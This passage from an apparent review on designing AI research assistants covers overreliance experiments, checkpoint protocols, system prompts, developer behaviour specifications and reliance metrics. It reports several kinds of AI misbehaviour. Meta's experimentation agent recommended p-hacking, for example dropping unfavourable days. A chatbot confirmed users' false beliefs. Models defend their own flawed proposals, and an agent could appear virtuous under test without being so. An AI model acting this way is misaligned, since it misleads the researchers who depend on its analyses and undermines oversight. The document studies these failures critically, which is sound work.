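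The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often and the "what if" group most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance, and neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" goes beyond these results. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were 55% lower in the assumptions group than in the control group. The experiment therefore gives a designer little reason to prefer either exercise to none.

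Other results are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In five other experiments, with 731 people in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This supports the earlier advice to link each claim to its exact passage. If the assistant asks the user to check a claim but gives her a 40-page paper with no page number, she has a strong reason to click through without checking.

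Making evidence easy to check may not be enough, however. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the claims in an answer to a scholarly question beside the evidence for them. Some participants kept trusting the answers even though they recognised the need to verify them.

### Althea and the test ten days later

Most experiments on forcing measure what people do while the AI is present. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, also tested what people could do without it ten days later. Althea is a fact-checking assistant built on a language model. The experiment had 961 American participants, who judged whether claims from the news and social media were supported, refuted or impossible to settle on the evidence. There were four conditions:

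- The **verdict** group saw Althea's overall judgment first, with a summary and sources.
- The **guided evidence** group chose between checking the source, looking up professional fact-checks, searching for evidence and reading opposing views. Althea asked for their opinion after each step and for a final decision at the end.
- The **self-search** group checked claims with whatever websites and tools they normally used.
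- The **control** group read unrelated news.

Ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without Althea. The first three groups to take part (verdict, guided evidence and control) also judged five claims they had seen before.

| | Verdict | Guided evidence | Self-search | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct immediately | 84.0% | 83.5% | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| Correct after ten days, same claims | 57.5% | 58.3% | – | 49.3% |
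| Correct after ten days, unseen claims | 60.8% | 58.7% | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| Returned after ten days | 70.6% | 74.5% | 45.8% | 67.3% |

Both versions of Althea helped a great deal at first. But on unseen claims, people who had used either version did no better than people who had only read the news. Withholding the opening verdict and making users work through the evidence did not by itself build skill. The guided group used more kinds of check than the verdict group (an average of 4.0 out of five, compared with 3.1), but using more kinds did not predict better accuracy later.

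The guided version gave participants verdicts as well as evidence. In one transcript, a participant doubts a claim that the language app Duolingo apologised for calling J. K. Rowling "mean". Althea replies with an interim verdict, "Not Enough Evidence", then shows a professional fact-check that rates the claim true, so a participant could reach the right answer by copying that rating.

The self-search result is the weakest part of the experiment, though it looks like a strong argument for practice. Churina and colleagues added this group after the other three and did not assign people to it at random. Fewer than half returned, and those who did may have been better at the task. When the researchers removed roughly the top third of the group's scores to allow for this, the group's average fell to between 63% and 67%, still higher than the other groups' averages but no longer significantly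 so.

The self-searchers who came back had already scored 75.8% in the first session, so their 77.1% shows no clear improvement, and they may have had the skill before the study. They also practised and took the test under similar conditions, whereas Althea's users took it without the tool they had practised with. Since the instructions allowed any tool, some self-searchers may have asked a chatbot. The self-searchers rated the second session 3.5 out of 5, while every other session in the study averaged at least 4.4.

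*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a cleaner experiment, which would randomly assign everyone to one of four groups. One group sees the AI's verdict first, one has to judge the evidence before seeing the same verdict, one practises without AI, and one does something unrelated. After a delay, all four judge new claims without AI. Trattner calls the difference between two groups' later scores the epistemic transfer effect, and its size depends heavily on the comparison group. In Churina and colleagues' data, the effect of the verdict version is −0.6 percentage points compared with reading the news and −16.3 compared with self-search. The first figure is no evidence that Althea damaged anyone's skill. If the second holds up, people who used Althea missed a chance to practise.

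### Loss of skill

Some experiments have found that people perform worse straight after losing access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others, the control group, without it. The researchers then removed the model without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the model solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped more of them (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

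That experiment probably exaggerated the gap. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak solvers could avoid exclusion by copying the model's answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test before anyone had access to AI, the gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

How people used the model seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a game. People who performed better with AI tended to perform worse without it, while those who most often explained their thinking aloud later did better than people who had never had AI help.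 In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. People chose how to use the AI in all three studies, so those who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated to begin with.

There is less evidence about professionals. Trattner cites an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. Something else that changed over the same period could have caused the drop. Trattner also cites an experiment on a decision-making task in which AI helped people immediately and caused no detectable loss of skill.

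Heavy reliance on an assistant could make a useful checkpoint harmful by weakening the user's ability to recognise errors. This loss matters even if the user always has a good assistant and would not mind losing other skills, such as long division. In the earlier example, a user who fixed half of an assistant's errors and spoiled 5% of its right answers could improve on any assistant less than about 91% accurate. If she lost practice and fixed only 30% of the errors, that limit would fall to about 86%. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, her checks would then reduce the final accuracy to 88.5%.

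### Assistants that ask questions

A Socratic assistant asks questions instead of giving answers, so the user keeps doing part of the work herself. NC State's *New Tool Uses AI to Help Undergraduates Think Critically About Research* describes Socratic Challenger, an eight-step process for developing a research question. In five of the steps, AI asks the student questions, such as whether she has found a real gap in the literature and what resources she would need, but she writes the research question herself. In a nine-week test with 45 ecology students, the median rating for every step was "Helped a lot". The test had no comparison group, so the ratings show that students valued the process but not whether it improved their questions.

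*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) compared three groups of secondary school students, 270 in total, as they considered how a community should respond to climate change. One group worked with an AI assistant that asked for evidence and raised missing viewpoints but would not make the decision. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and a third had ordinary lessons. Scores for reasoning quality rose most in the AI group, and within it, students who more often checked the assistant's claims against the sources improved more. But Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each condition, so differences between classes or teachers could explain part of the result.

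Questions from the assistant slow down someone who only needs a fact. A user who asks how many patients a trial enrolled should get the number.

### The PAUSE protocol

In November 2026, Celik and Al-Hashimi proposed the Socratic Pause, a checkpoint for research decisions. An AI contribution stays provisional until the researcher has worked through five steps whose initials spell PAUSE. In their example, a team used AI to design a robot controller and write the code that simulates it. The robot follows its path more accurately in the simulation, and the team is about to treat the controller as ready for real hardware.

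| Step | What the researcher does | What the robot team does |
|---|---|---|
| **P**in down the claim | States exactly what she has to decide | Adds the operating conditions and a safety requirement, which a lower average error can't satisfy by itself |
| **A**sk and challenge | Looks for an objection that could change the decision | Asks what a control engineer would question about the simulation and the older controller used for comparison |
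| **U**ncover assumptions and alternatives | Finds out what must be true, and what else could explain the result | Discovers that nobody compared the simulated sensor noise with real sensors, or tuned the older controller as carefully |
| **S**crutinise the evidence | Checks against sources, tests or observations outside the conversation | Measures the real noise, reruns the simulation and schedules hardware tests |
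| **E**xercise judgement | Chooses an outcome and records it | Defers the claim, because a fair comparison with the older controller is still missing |

The researcher can respond to the contribution in four ways. She can accept it for a stated use, so accepting an idea for discussion does not approve it for publication. She can revise it and examine the new version. If she rejects it, she writes down why, so that it isn't reintroduced unnoticed. If she defers it, she specifies what evidence is missing.

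Every outcome goes into a decision record, which can be a page in a notebook. The record includes the claim, its intended use, the checks performed, anything unresolved, and the decision with a brief reason. For important decisions, it also includes the reviewer's name and the date. A deferred claim needs a time or condition for revisiting it.

The records help a team keep track of what Celik and Al-Hashimi call verification debt, the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a contribution. The debt becomes more dangerous as other work comes to depend on the contribution. Suppose the robot team cites the controller's lower error in a grant application, a conference paper and an order for new motors. If the older controller performs just as well after proper tuning, all three would need to be reconsidered. A map linking each claim to the claims that rely on it would show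 the team what to recheck.

The protocol is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it in a controlled study. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest comparing it with unrestricted use of AI, an ordinary checklist and a delay of the same length, to see which group of researchers is least likely to carry forward a planted error. The delay matters because any benefit might come just from having more time to think.

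### How checkpoints fail

People may approve outputs by habit. A user who has approved 50 search results without needing to correct any has learned that reading them makes no difference, and she'll probably approve the 51st without reading it. The risk is greatest when approval takes one click. CoSLR, a system for literature reviews, works this way. Its agents draft each stage, and the researcher must approve the search strategy, select the papers and approve the final report.

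In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try CoSLR for about 15 minutes and then asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 35% answered 4 or 5. People who expected the system to save more time tended to trust it more. Yet about 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand.

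In these answers, a substantial minority said they trust unchecked output right after using a system with mandatory checkpoints. The answers don't show that anyone skipped a check, because the researchers did not observe how people behaved at the checkpoints. Some participants may have read "additional" as meaning checks beyond the ones they had just completed. The answers also don't show overtrust, because the researchers did not measure how accurate the summaries were. To find out whether people check, an evaluator would have to observe what they open and whether they notice errors.

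A checkpoint can also fail because the assistant defends its own proposal. If the robot team asks the model whether its comparison was fair, it may produce a fluent justification based on the same mistaken assumption. Celik and Al-Hashimi allow a model to criticise its own work to find errors, but not as a substitute for a source, test or observation. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions, so the questions could miss whatever the model had missed. Some of the people interviewed seem to have used the exercise to understand the plan rather than to test it. One said it "helped me understand what the AI's motivation was".

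Frequent stops can also interrupt useful exploration. A participant in the Althea experiment wanted to find out who owned a trust mentioned in one of the claims, but the assistant steered her back to the original question. The trust's ownership might have been the most valuable thing to investigate. During a brainstorm, a user should be able to follow a weak idea for half an hour without defending it. The assistant should stop her when she is about to choose a measurement because of the idea or put it in a paper.

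### Where to put a checkpoint

Celik and Al-Hashimi say that the depth of a pause should depend on the consequences of the decision, how easily it can be reversed and how familiar the researcher is with the field. The earlier formula for checking can turn this into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong output would do and *T* the cost of stopping. As before, the user fixes a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the right outputs. Stopping is worthwhile if

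*H*(*pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*) > *T*.

*H* depends on the consequences of a mistake, and is lower when the mistake is easy to undo. Expertise affects *c* and *f*. In the invented examples below, the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a stop takes half an hour, and harm is measured in hours of wasted work.

| | Specialist, hard to undo | Specialist, easy to undo | Newcomer, hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
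| Errors fixed (*c*) | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Right outputs spoiled (*f*) | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Harm from a wrong output | 100 hours | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| Expected saving from the check | 3.2 hours | 0.16 hours | −2.5 hours |
| Stop this user? | Yes | No | No, find a better checker |

The newcomer's check would do harm even if it took no time, because she would introduce more errors than she corrected. Asking her to approve the output would only make it look as if someone competent had checked it.

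The risk at each stage is a good guide to where checkpoints belong, but expertise should decide who does the checking. Islam and colleagues would set the strength of a checkpoint by risk rather than the user's role, because they found no significant difference in trust between researchers and other participants. But their sample was too small to detect anything except a large difference, and people who call themselves researchers may not know the subject.

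For the dementia review, the rule gives roughly these results:

- **Easy to undo and unlikely to do much harm**, such as trying another search term: let the assistant continue and keep a log.
- **Easy to undo now but costly later**, such as the criteria for including studies: stop once, before other work depends on the choice.
- **Hard to undo, with a user who knows the subject**, such as publishing a claim that the drug prevents dementia: have her write down her own conclusion from the evidence before she sees the assistant's, then explain any difference between the two.
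- **Hard to undo, with a user who doesn't know the subject**: send the question to someone who does, or use a test that doesn't depend on her judgment, such as rerunning the analysis.

A doctoral student who needs the practice can still do the check as an exercise, and her supervisor can decide whether her correction goes into the review.

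## Building the behaviour into instructions, interface and training

A designer can implement checkpoints, linked passages and honest wording by instructing the model, changing the software around it, or training the model differently. Instructions take minutes to change, but a model may not follow them. Software can block a report that lacks a source, but only if the report passes through that software. Training affects what a model does in situations that no instruction covers, but it is slow, its effects are hard to predict, and most companies that build research tools use a model that someone else trained.

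### A sample system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Users often can't see it. Here is a short one for a research assistant, with the reason for each line.

| Instruction to the model | Reason |
|---|---|
| If the evidence supports an answer, give it first, with the main reason for it and the main reason to doubt it. | The user gets a verdict she can argue with. Without this line, the others could push the model into evasive hedging. |
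| Link each important claim to the passage or table row it comes from, and mark your own inferences. | She can check a claim quickly and knows which claims have no source. |
| When you explain a result, include any rival explanation that a feasible check could rule out. | She might otherwise investigate only the explanation she saw first. |
| Do all calculations in code. List every analysis you ran, including those that found nothing. | She can rerun the figures and see whether a striking result was one of many attempts. |
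| Let the user decide how much evidence is enough, and show what follows from each choice. | The decision depends on which mistake she thinks is worse. |
| If her next step depends on a claim that the evidence contradicts, object and show the source. Change your conclusion only for a new reason, and state that reason. | This guards against sycophancy. |
| If she asks for a short answer, give one, and keep the links. | Many questions need only a fact. |

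Imagine a trial of a blood pressure drug in which equal numbers of people took the drug and a placebo, among both women and men. There were 40 strokes among women on the drug and 67 among women on the placebo. For men, the figures were 45 and 56. A user asks whether the drug works better in women. Without the prompt, an assistant might reply:

> Yes, the drug works better in women. It reduced their strokes by a significant 40% but had no significant effect in men, so doctors should mainly prescribe it to women.

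With the prompt, it might reply:

> The trial doesn't show that the drug works better in women. Strokes were 40% lower in women and 20% lower in men, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 29% of the time if the drug worked equally well in both. The overall result, 31% fewer strokes, is more dependable. But there were too few strokes to rule out a real difference between women and men, and a larger trial could find one. I ran two analyses, one comparing women with men and one of everyone together.

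In the first reply, the assistant treats "significant in women, not significant in men" as evidence of a difference between them. To test for a difference, it has to compare the two effects directly. They differ by 0.30 on a logarithmic scale, and the standard error of that difference is √(1/40 + 1/67 + 1/45 + 1/56), or 0.28, so the gap is about the size that chance typically produces. The assistant also decides who should get the drug, which depends on values as well as facts.

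Both replies are invented. A real model with this prompt might still produce the first, because models don't reliably follow instructions, as the tests of summaries showed. The prompt also can't ensure that the model lists every analysis it ran. If it ran twenty comparisons and listed two, the user would see nothing wrong.

### What the surrounding software can enforce

Meta has built an agent that handles this problem mostly in ordinary code. The agent helps staff with A/B tests, which compare the behaviour of users randomly assigned to one of two versions of a product. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but fixed code computes every number in the tables and figures of the agent's reports.

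Suppose a team asks for a report every morning on how its experiment is doing. The model first looks up which days have data and then requests results for those days. The tools reject any date outside the experiment before producing a number. A required check retrieves the platform's findings on whether the data are sound. The model then fills in a report template. If a section is empty, or a table doesn't point to the output of an analysis tool, the software blocks the report until the model repairs it. The software therefore enforces a link to the evidence, whereas claim links depend on the model following instructions.

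At first the agent wrote its own Python code to reach Meta's data, and many mistakes surfaced only when the code ran. Daley and colleagues replaced most of this with fixed commands, which ruled out some analyses but made the common ones dependable. The agent can still write its own queries. When a metric looked odd, it used them to find within ten minutes that the system was counting some data twice, a problem that would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

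The team also limited the agent to reference documents that experts had approved, and its answers improved. Designers of a literature assistant should be careful about copying this, because users need to see both studies when two disagree, whereas a disagreement between two company manuals probably means that one is out of date.

The evidence that these constraints work is encouraging but thin. In the three most-used kinds of report, repeated reports were more alike with the template than with free writing, but this shows only that the template improves consistency, not accuracy. When the team connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where no template applied, a language model rated its answers noticeably less accurate. Daley and colleagues call this the clearest evidence that the template makes the agent more accurate. But forum questions may be harder or vaguer than requests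 for results, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

They also found a weakness that no template fixes. The agent loads its detailed instructions only when a request seems to call for them. If it fails to load the right ones, it doesn't follow them, and no error message appears.

### How eagerness to help becomes p-hacking

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then presenting that result as if no other analysis had been tried. Experimenters at Meta wanted good news about their products, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended ways to get it, such as dropping days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked for this outright. One asked if there was "any 7-day period" in which the result was significant. Another named a date that kept the result from being significant and asked the agent to look for valid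 reasons to remove it.

Suppose that a change to a product has no effect at all and the experiment lasts 28 days. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The experiment contains four separate weeks, and the chance that at least one of them looks significant is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

There are 22 seven-day periods if they can overlap. Because they share data, the chance of at least one false positive among all 22 is less than 1 − 0.95²², or 68%, but it must be more than 19%. Searching them all would once have taken an analyst hours, which discouraged people from trying, but the agent does it in seconds.

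Validated tools can't prevent p-hacking, because every number in the resulting report would be correct. The fault lies in how someone chose the number, so the team has to make that choice before seeing the data. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added after the results were known, and experiments extended after someone looked at them. People can look anywhere when debugging, but a decision to launch should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed in advance. The audits come too late to stop someone from seeing a flattering result, and Daley and colleagues don't report how common p-hacking was or how much the audits reduced it.

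A literature assistant could apply the same rule earlier. The user would record her outcome, comparison and inclusion criteria before the assistant opened any studies, and the software would save them with a timestamp. She could still explore other questions afterwards, but the software would label those results "exploratory" in the report. In the stroke example, a comparison of women and men would carry that label unless she had recorded it beforehand.

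### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Designers can't anticipate every conversation in fixed code, so much depends on how the model behaves where the code doesn't constrain it. Two developers have published detailed accounts of the behaviour they want, and neither asks the model to avoid all claims of authority.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It accepts that people will depend on AI for information they can't easily verify, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided the source is reliable enough and their trust is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". It also accepts any reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has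 said she wants to improve.

Anthropic's position is closer to Hexsel's defence of deference than to the Knowledge-Building Partner. A rule of never claiming authority would forbid any case in which a user accepts an answer on the assistant's word, while Anthropic objects only if the assistant is unreliable or the user would trust it just as much if it were. It is hard for a user to base her trust on reliability, because a general-purpose chatbot rarely shows her how often it is right about questions like hers. The opening sections of the later version of *Claude's Constitution* on Anthropic's website have only minor wording changes from the January text.

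An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec introduced a principle called "Seek the truth together", which compares the model to a human assistant of high integrity. Under it, the model should help users make their own decisions without steering them towards an agenda. It should default to objectivity but may explore any point of view.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganises the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. This distinction is useful for a research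 assistant, which can give the best case that a drug protects memory when a user asks for it, but shouldn't treat her enthusiasm for the drug as a request for that case.

Avoiding an agenda is different from avoiding authority, though. A model with no agenda can still state flatly that a drug doesn't work and give the user nothing to examine. The Model Spec therefore permits some replies that a design that avoids claiming authority would rule out. It also calls for the model to exert some influence. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about requests a user might later regret, such as sending an angry email. The model can raise considerations that help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about her eventual decision as a decision she has made. The model still influences her by choosing which considerations to raise.

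The two documents would probably lead to similar replies in most research conversations. If a doctoral student says she wants to get better at writing literature reviews and then asks for a finished one, Anthropic's document gives the model grounds to infer that complete dependence isn't in her interest, while OpenAI's allows it to point out the conflict between her two wishes but requires it to leave the choice to her. Under either document, a sensible reply would offer to comment on her draft and still write the review if she said she needed it by Friday. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases, and a request like the student's would be a better test.

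### How far the models comply

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, its published standard for model behaviour. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how far older OpenAI models fell short of the version in force in March. They wrote 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

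| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe report that honesty and transparency improved between generations. Part of the overall rise may have occurred because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models. The model that graded the replies also received the best score, and a model may favour replies like its own. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be due to chance.

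These results provide little evidence about whether a model would steer a researcher. The 596 prompts cover 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. A model that broke a clause a third of the time would still pass three independent prompts about 30% of the time. The prompts are also short, everyday conversations with no agents or tools, so they wouldn't detect an assistant that slowly adopts a user's pet theory over fifty messages.

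### Why approval is a poor teacher

Developers often train models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. A person who takes a minute to decide can tell whether an answer sounds complete and agrees with her, but she may have no way to tell whether it is true. An answer like "We can't tell from this trial" tends to look weaker even when it is right.

Training can also turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Suppose that raters choose the complete-sounding answer over the candid one 60% of the time. A common method converts these choices into rewards and then makes high-reward answers more likely, while a penalty of strength β holds the model near its original behaviour. In the idealised version of this method, training multiplies the odds of the complete-sounding answer by

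(0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

If the model originally gave each kind of answer half the time, it would give the complete-sounding one 69% of the time with β = 0.5 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1, though no rater wanted it that often. This does no harm when the complete-sounding answer is better, as it often is, but if the raters couldn't tell those cases from the others, training will favour the complete-sounding answer in both.

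Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* suggests that ratings from ordinary users have the same problem. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting her, and in another, it wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common on subjects such as relationships.

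Users rated conversations with more potential for disempowerment higher than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments to their detriment. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations favourably.

Most of these conversations had nothing to do with research, only some users leave ratings, and a model classified the conversations. The finding about false beliefs still matters for a research assistant, because a user can't lower her rating for an error she hasn't noticed. If a summary convinces her that a weak trial proved a benefit, she will probably rate it highly, and training on that rating will encourage more summaries like it.

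A developer can make the feedback more informative. Raters could see the linked passages and try to check a claim before they score the answer. Users could rate an answer again a month later, when they know how it held up. For questions with known answers, a developer can reward accurate confidence directly instead of relying on approval. One method penalises the model by the squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If claims of some kind are true 70% of the time, a model that states 90% receives an average penalty of 0.25, and a model that states 70% receives 0.21. The model minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it has reason to expect. Open research questions have no known answers to score against, so the developer has to hope that the model will also state accurate confidence on those.

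Training the model never to give verdicts would be a crude alternative. Askell and colleagues warn that narrow rules can have broad effects. For example, a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when it does the person no good, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A model taught always to withhold its conclusion might learn the same thing. It's hard for outsiders to judge how well Anthropic avoids this. The law scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, points out that the constitution gives little detail on how Anthropic uses it in training.

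### Proposals for trustworthy epistemic agents

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, looks beyond individual products. It defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals such as knowledge or understanding without sustained human input and shapes what other people can come to know. An agent that runs a literature review overnight and posts the result on a shared site would fit. The definition applies whether or not the agent has beliefs, since its effects on people are the same.

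They want such an agent to have three properties that outsiders can verify: demonstrated competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Meta's agent illustrates what these might involve. Its developers test it daily on questions with answers supplied by experts, which is evidence of competence. Each table links to the analysis behind it, so a reader who doubts a figure can check it for mistakes. The agent was still willing to p-hack, a failure of virtue that neither the tests nor the links prevented.

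Marchal and colleagues also call for changes outside the agent, including technical systems that record provenance and "knowledge sanctuaries" that protect people's resilience. They fear that AI could weaken people's skills and that people may stop reviewing what agents produce. A research group could create a small knowledge sanctuary by having each member do one review a year without an assistant. These are proposals, not findings. Virtue may be the hardest quality to verify in an agent, since an agent can show all the signs of it during a test without having it.

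### Who sets the default

A user in a hurry may want a direct answer, while the hospital or journal that is accountable for her work may want every claim checked. The developer sets the default for when neither has stated a preference, and many users will never change it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let others change some of their models' behaviour. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the limits the business sets. For example, a debate-practice app can turn off Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives, and a user can ask for harsh feedback on her work. OpenAI has some rules that nobody outside the company can change, some defaults that a user can change by asking, and weaker guidelines that the model can set aside when the context suggests it should.

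A research assistant should let the user switch off anything that mainly protects her own time, learning or independence, but it shouldn't let her remove what other people need to check her work.

| Setting | Sensible default | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for her idea before showing suggestions | On for a new project, off for quick questions | The user |
| Questions that make her reason before she sees an answer | Off | The user, unless a course requires them |
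| Evidence shown before the verdict | Off | The user |
| Objections to a claim her next step depends on | On, once per claim | The user, until there is new evidence |
| A stop before work that is costly to undo | On | The user for private work, the institution for shared work |
| Record of sources and analyses | On | Nobody, though she can hide it from view |
| Accurate statements of confidence | On | Nobody, though she can ask for fewer words |

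By this principle, an assistant should answer a user who types "just tell me" but keep the link in case she or a critic wants it later.

People who can switch off protections may switch off the ones they need most, since those tended to be the least popular in the carbohydrate experiment. But if they resent a stop they can't switch off, they may learn to click through it. An institution would do better to require only a few stops, before publication or patient care.

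Developers also have their own interests. They earn more if people enjoy the product and return to it, so a default that pleases users isn't always one that serves them. Shany sees a possible conflict between the loyalty Anthropic expects from Claude and the company's aim of building an environment in which people's trust is deserved. For example, a researcher comparing AI systems might ask Claude whether a rival's model is more accurate than Anthropic's. A university that buys an assistant could reduce such problems by setting the defaults itself and keeping its own record of how often the answers are right.

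## Measuring helpfulness against overtrust

Accuracy measures how reliable an assistant is, but not whether its users accept the right answers and catch the wrong ones. To measure that, an evaluator has to give people questions with known answers, let them work with the assistant, and compare their final answers with the assistant's.

### The measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | Wrong answers the user accepts ÷ wrong answers the assistant gives |
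| Underreliance rate | Right answers the user rejects ÷ right answers the assistant gives |
| Relative AI reliance | Times she switches from a wrong answer to the assistant's right one ÷ times she starts out wrong and the assistant is right |
| Relative self-reliance | Times she keeps her right answer against the assistant's wrong one ÷ times she starts out right and the assistant is wrong |
| Final accuracy | Correct final answers ÷ all questions |
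| Time | Minutes from the question to the final answer, including checks |
| Later unaided performance | Correct answers to new questions without the assistant ÷ new questions |

The two relative measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone, then sees the assistant's answers and can change her own. She starts out wrong on 30 questions that the assistant gets right, and she switches to its answer on 18 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She starts out right on 10 that the assistant gets wrong, and she keeps her answer on 7, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. She and the assistant agree from the start on the other 60, so an evaluator learns nothing about her judgment from her accepting its answer.

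Some studies report only the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. In this example, it is 21 out of 40. It would be the same if she had adopted all 10 of the assistant's wrong answers and only 11 of its right ones.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was right on half of the reviews they saw. When it highlighted the words behind its judgment, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues infer that people had not simply followed the AI more often. But the data are also consistent with a fall in self-reliance of about 10 points, so people may have done just that.

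Asking for a first answer may change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure, since it is one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) add that people may cling to their first guess, and that in many real settings they never make one. An evaluator could ask for first answers on a random fifth of the questions and check whether people behave differently on the rest.

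Schoeffer and colleagues also explain why neither acceptance nor accuracy is enough by itself. If an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions and a user accepts seven of its answers, she could finish with anywhere from 4 to 10 correct, depending on which seven she accepts. Accuracy can rise merely because people accept more of a good system's answers, even if they are no better at judging them.

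Most of the 22 reliance studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) involved classification, where a user accepts or rejects a fixed answer. Research rarely consists of yes-or-no questions, and a user of a research assistant can also rewrite a paragraph, keep half of it or suspend judgment. One way to measure reliance in such cases is to split the assistant's text into separate claims and record whether each false claim remains in the user's final version.

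Testing how well people later perform without the assistant requires a comparison group, because people forget and also learn from other sources. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a randomised experiment in Turkey in which high school students who studied maths with AI learned less than those who practised without it. The article also notes that an AI tutor that withholds answers until students have reasoned should make them spend longer on each problem, so faster work may be a bad sign if the aim is to learn.

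### Why ratings can't replace these measures

Users' reports of how much they trust an assistant are a poor guide to their behaviour, though they are easier to collect than observations of what users do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Even if self-reports matched behaviour perfectly, they would not distinguish helpfulness from overtrust, because users can follow wrong advice as well as right advice.

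Trust scores can also fall when a design is working. In the same study, people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. If that pattern holds for research assistants, a design that persuades users to open the sources could receive lower trust scores. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting changed how people responded to correct advice, but their average trust was nearly the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it.

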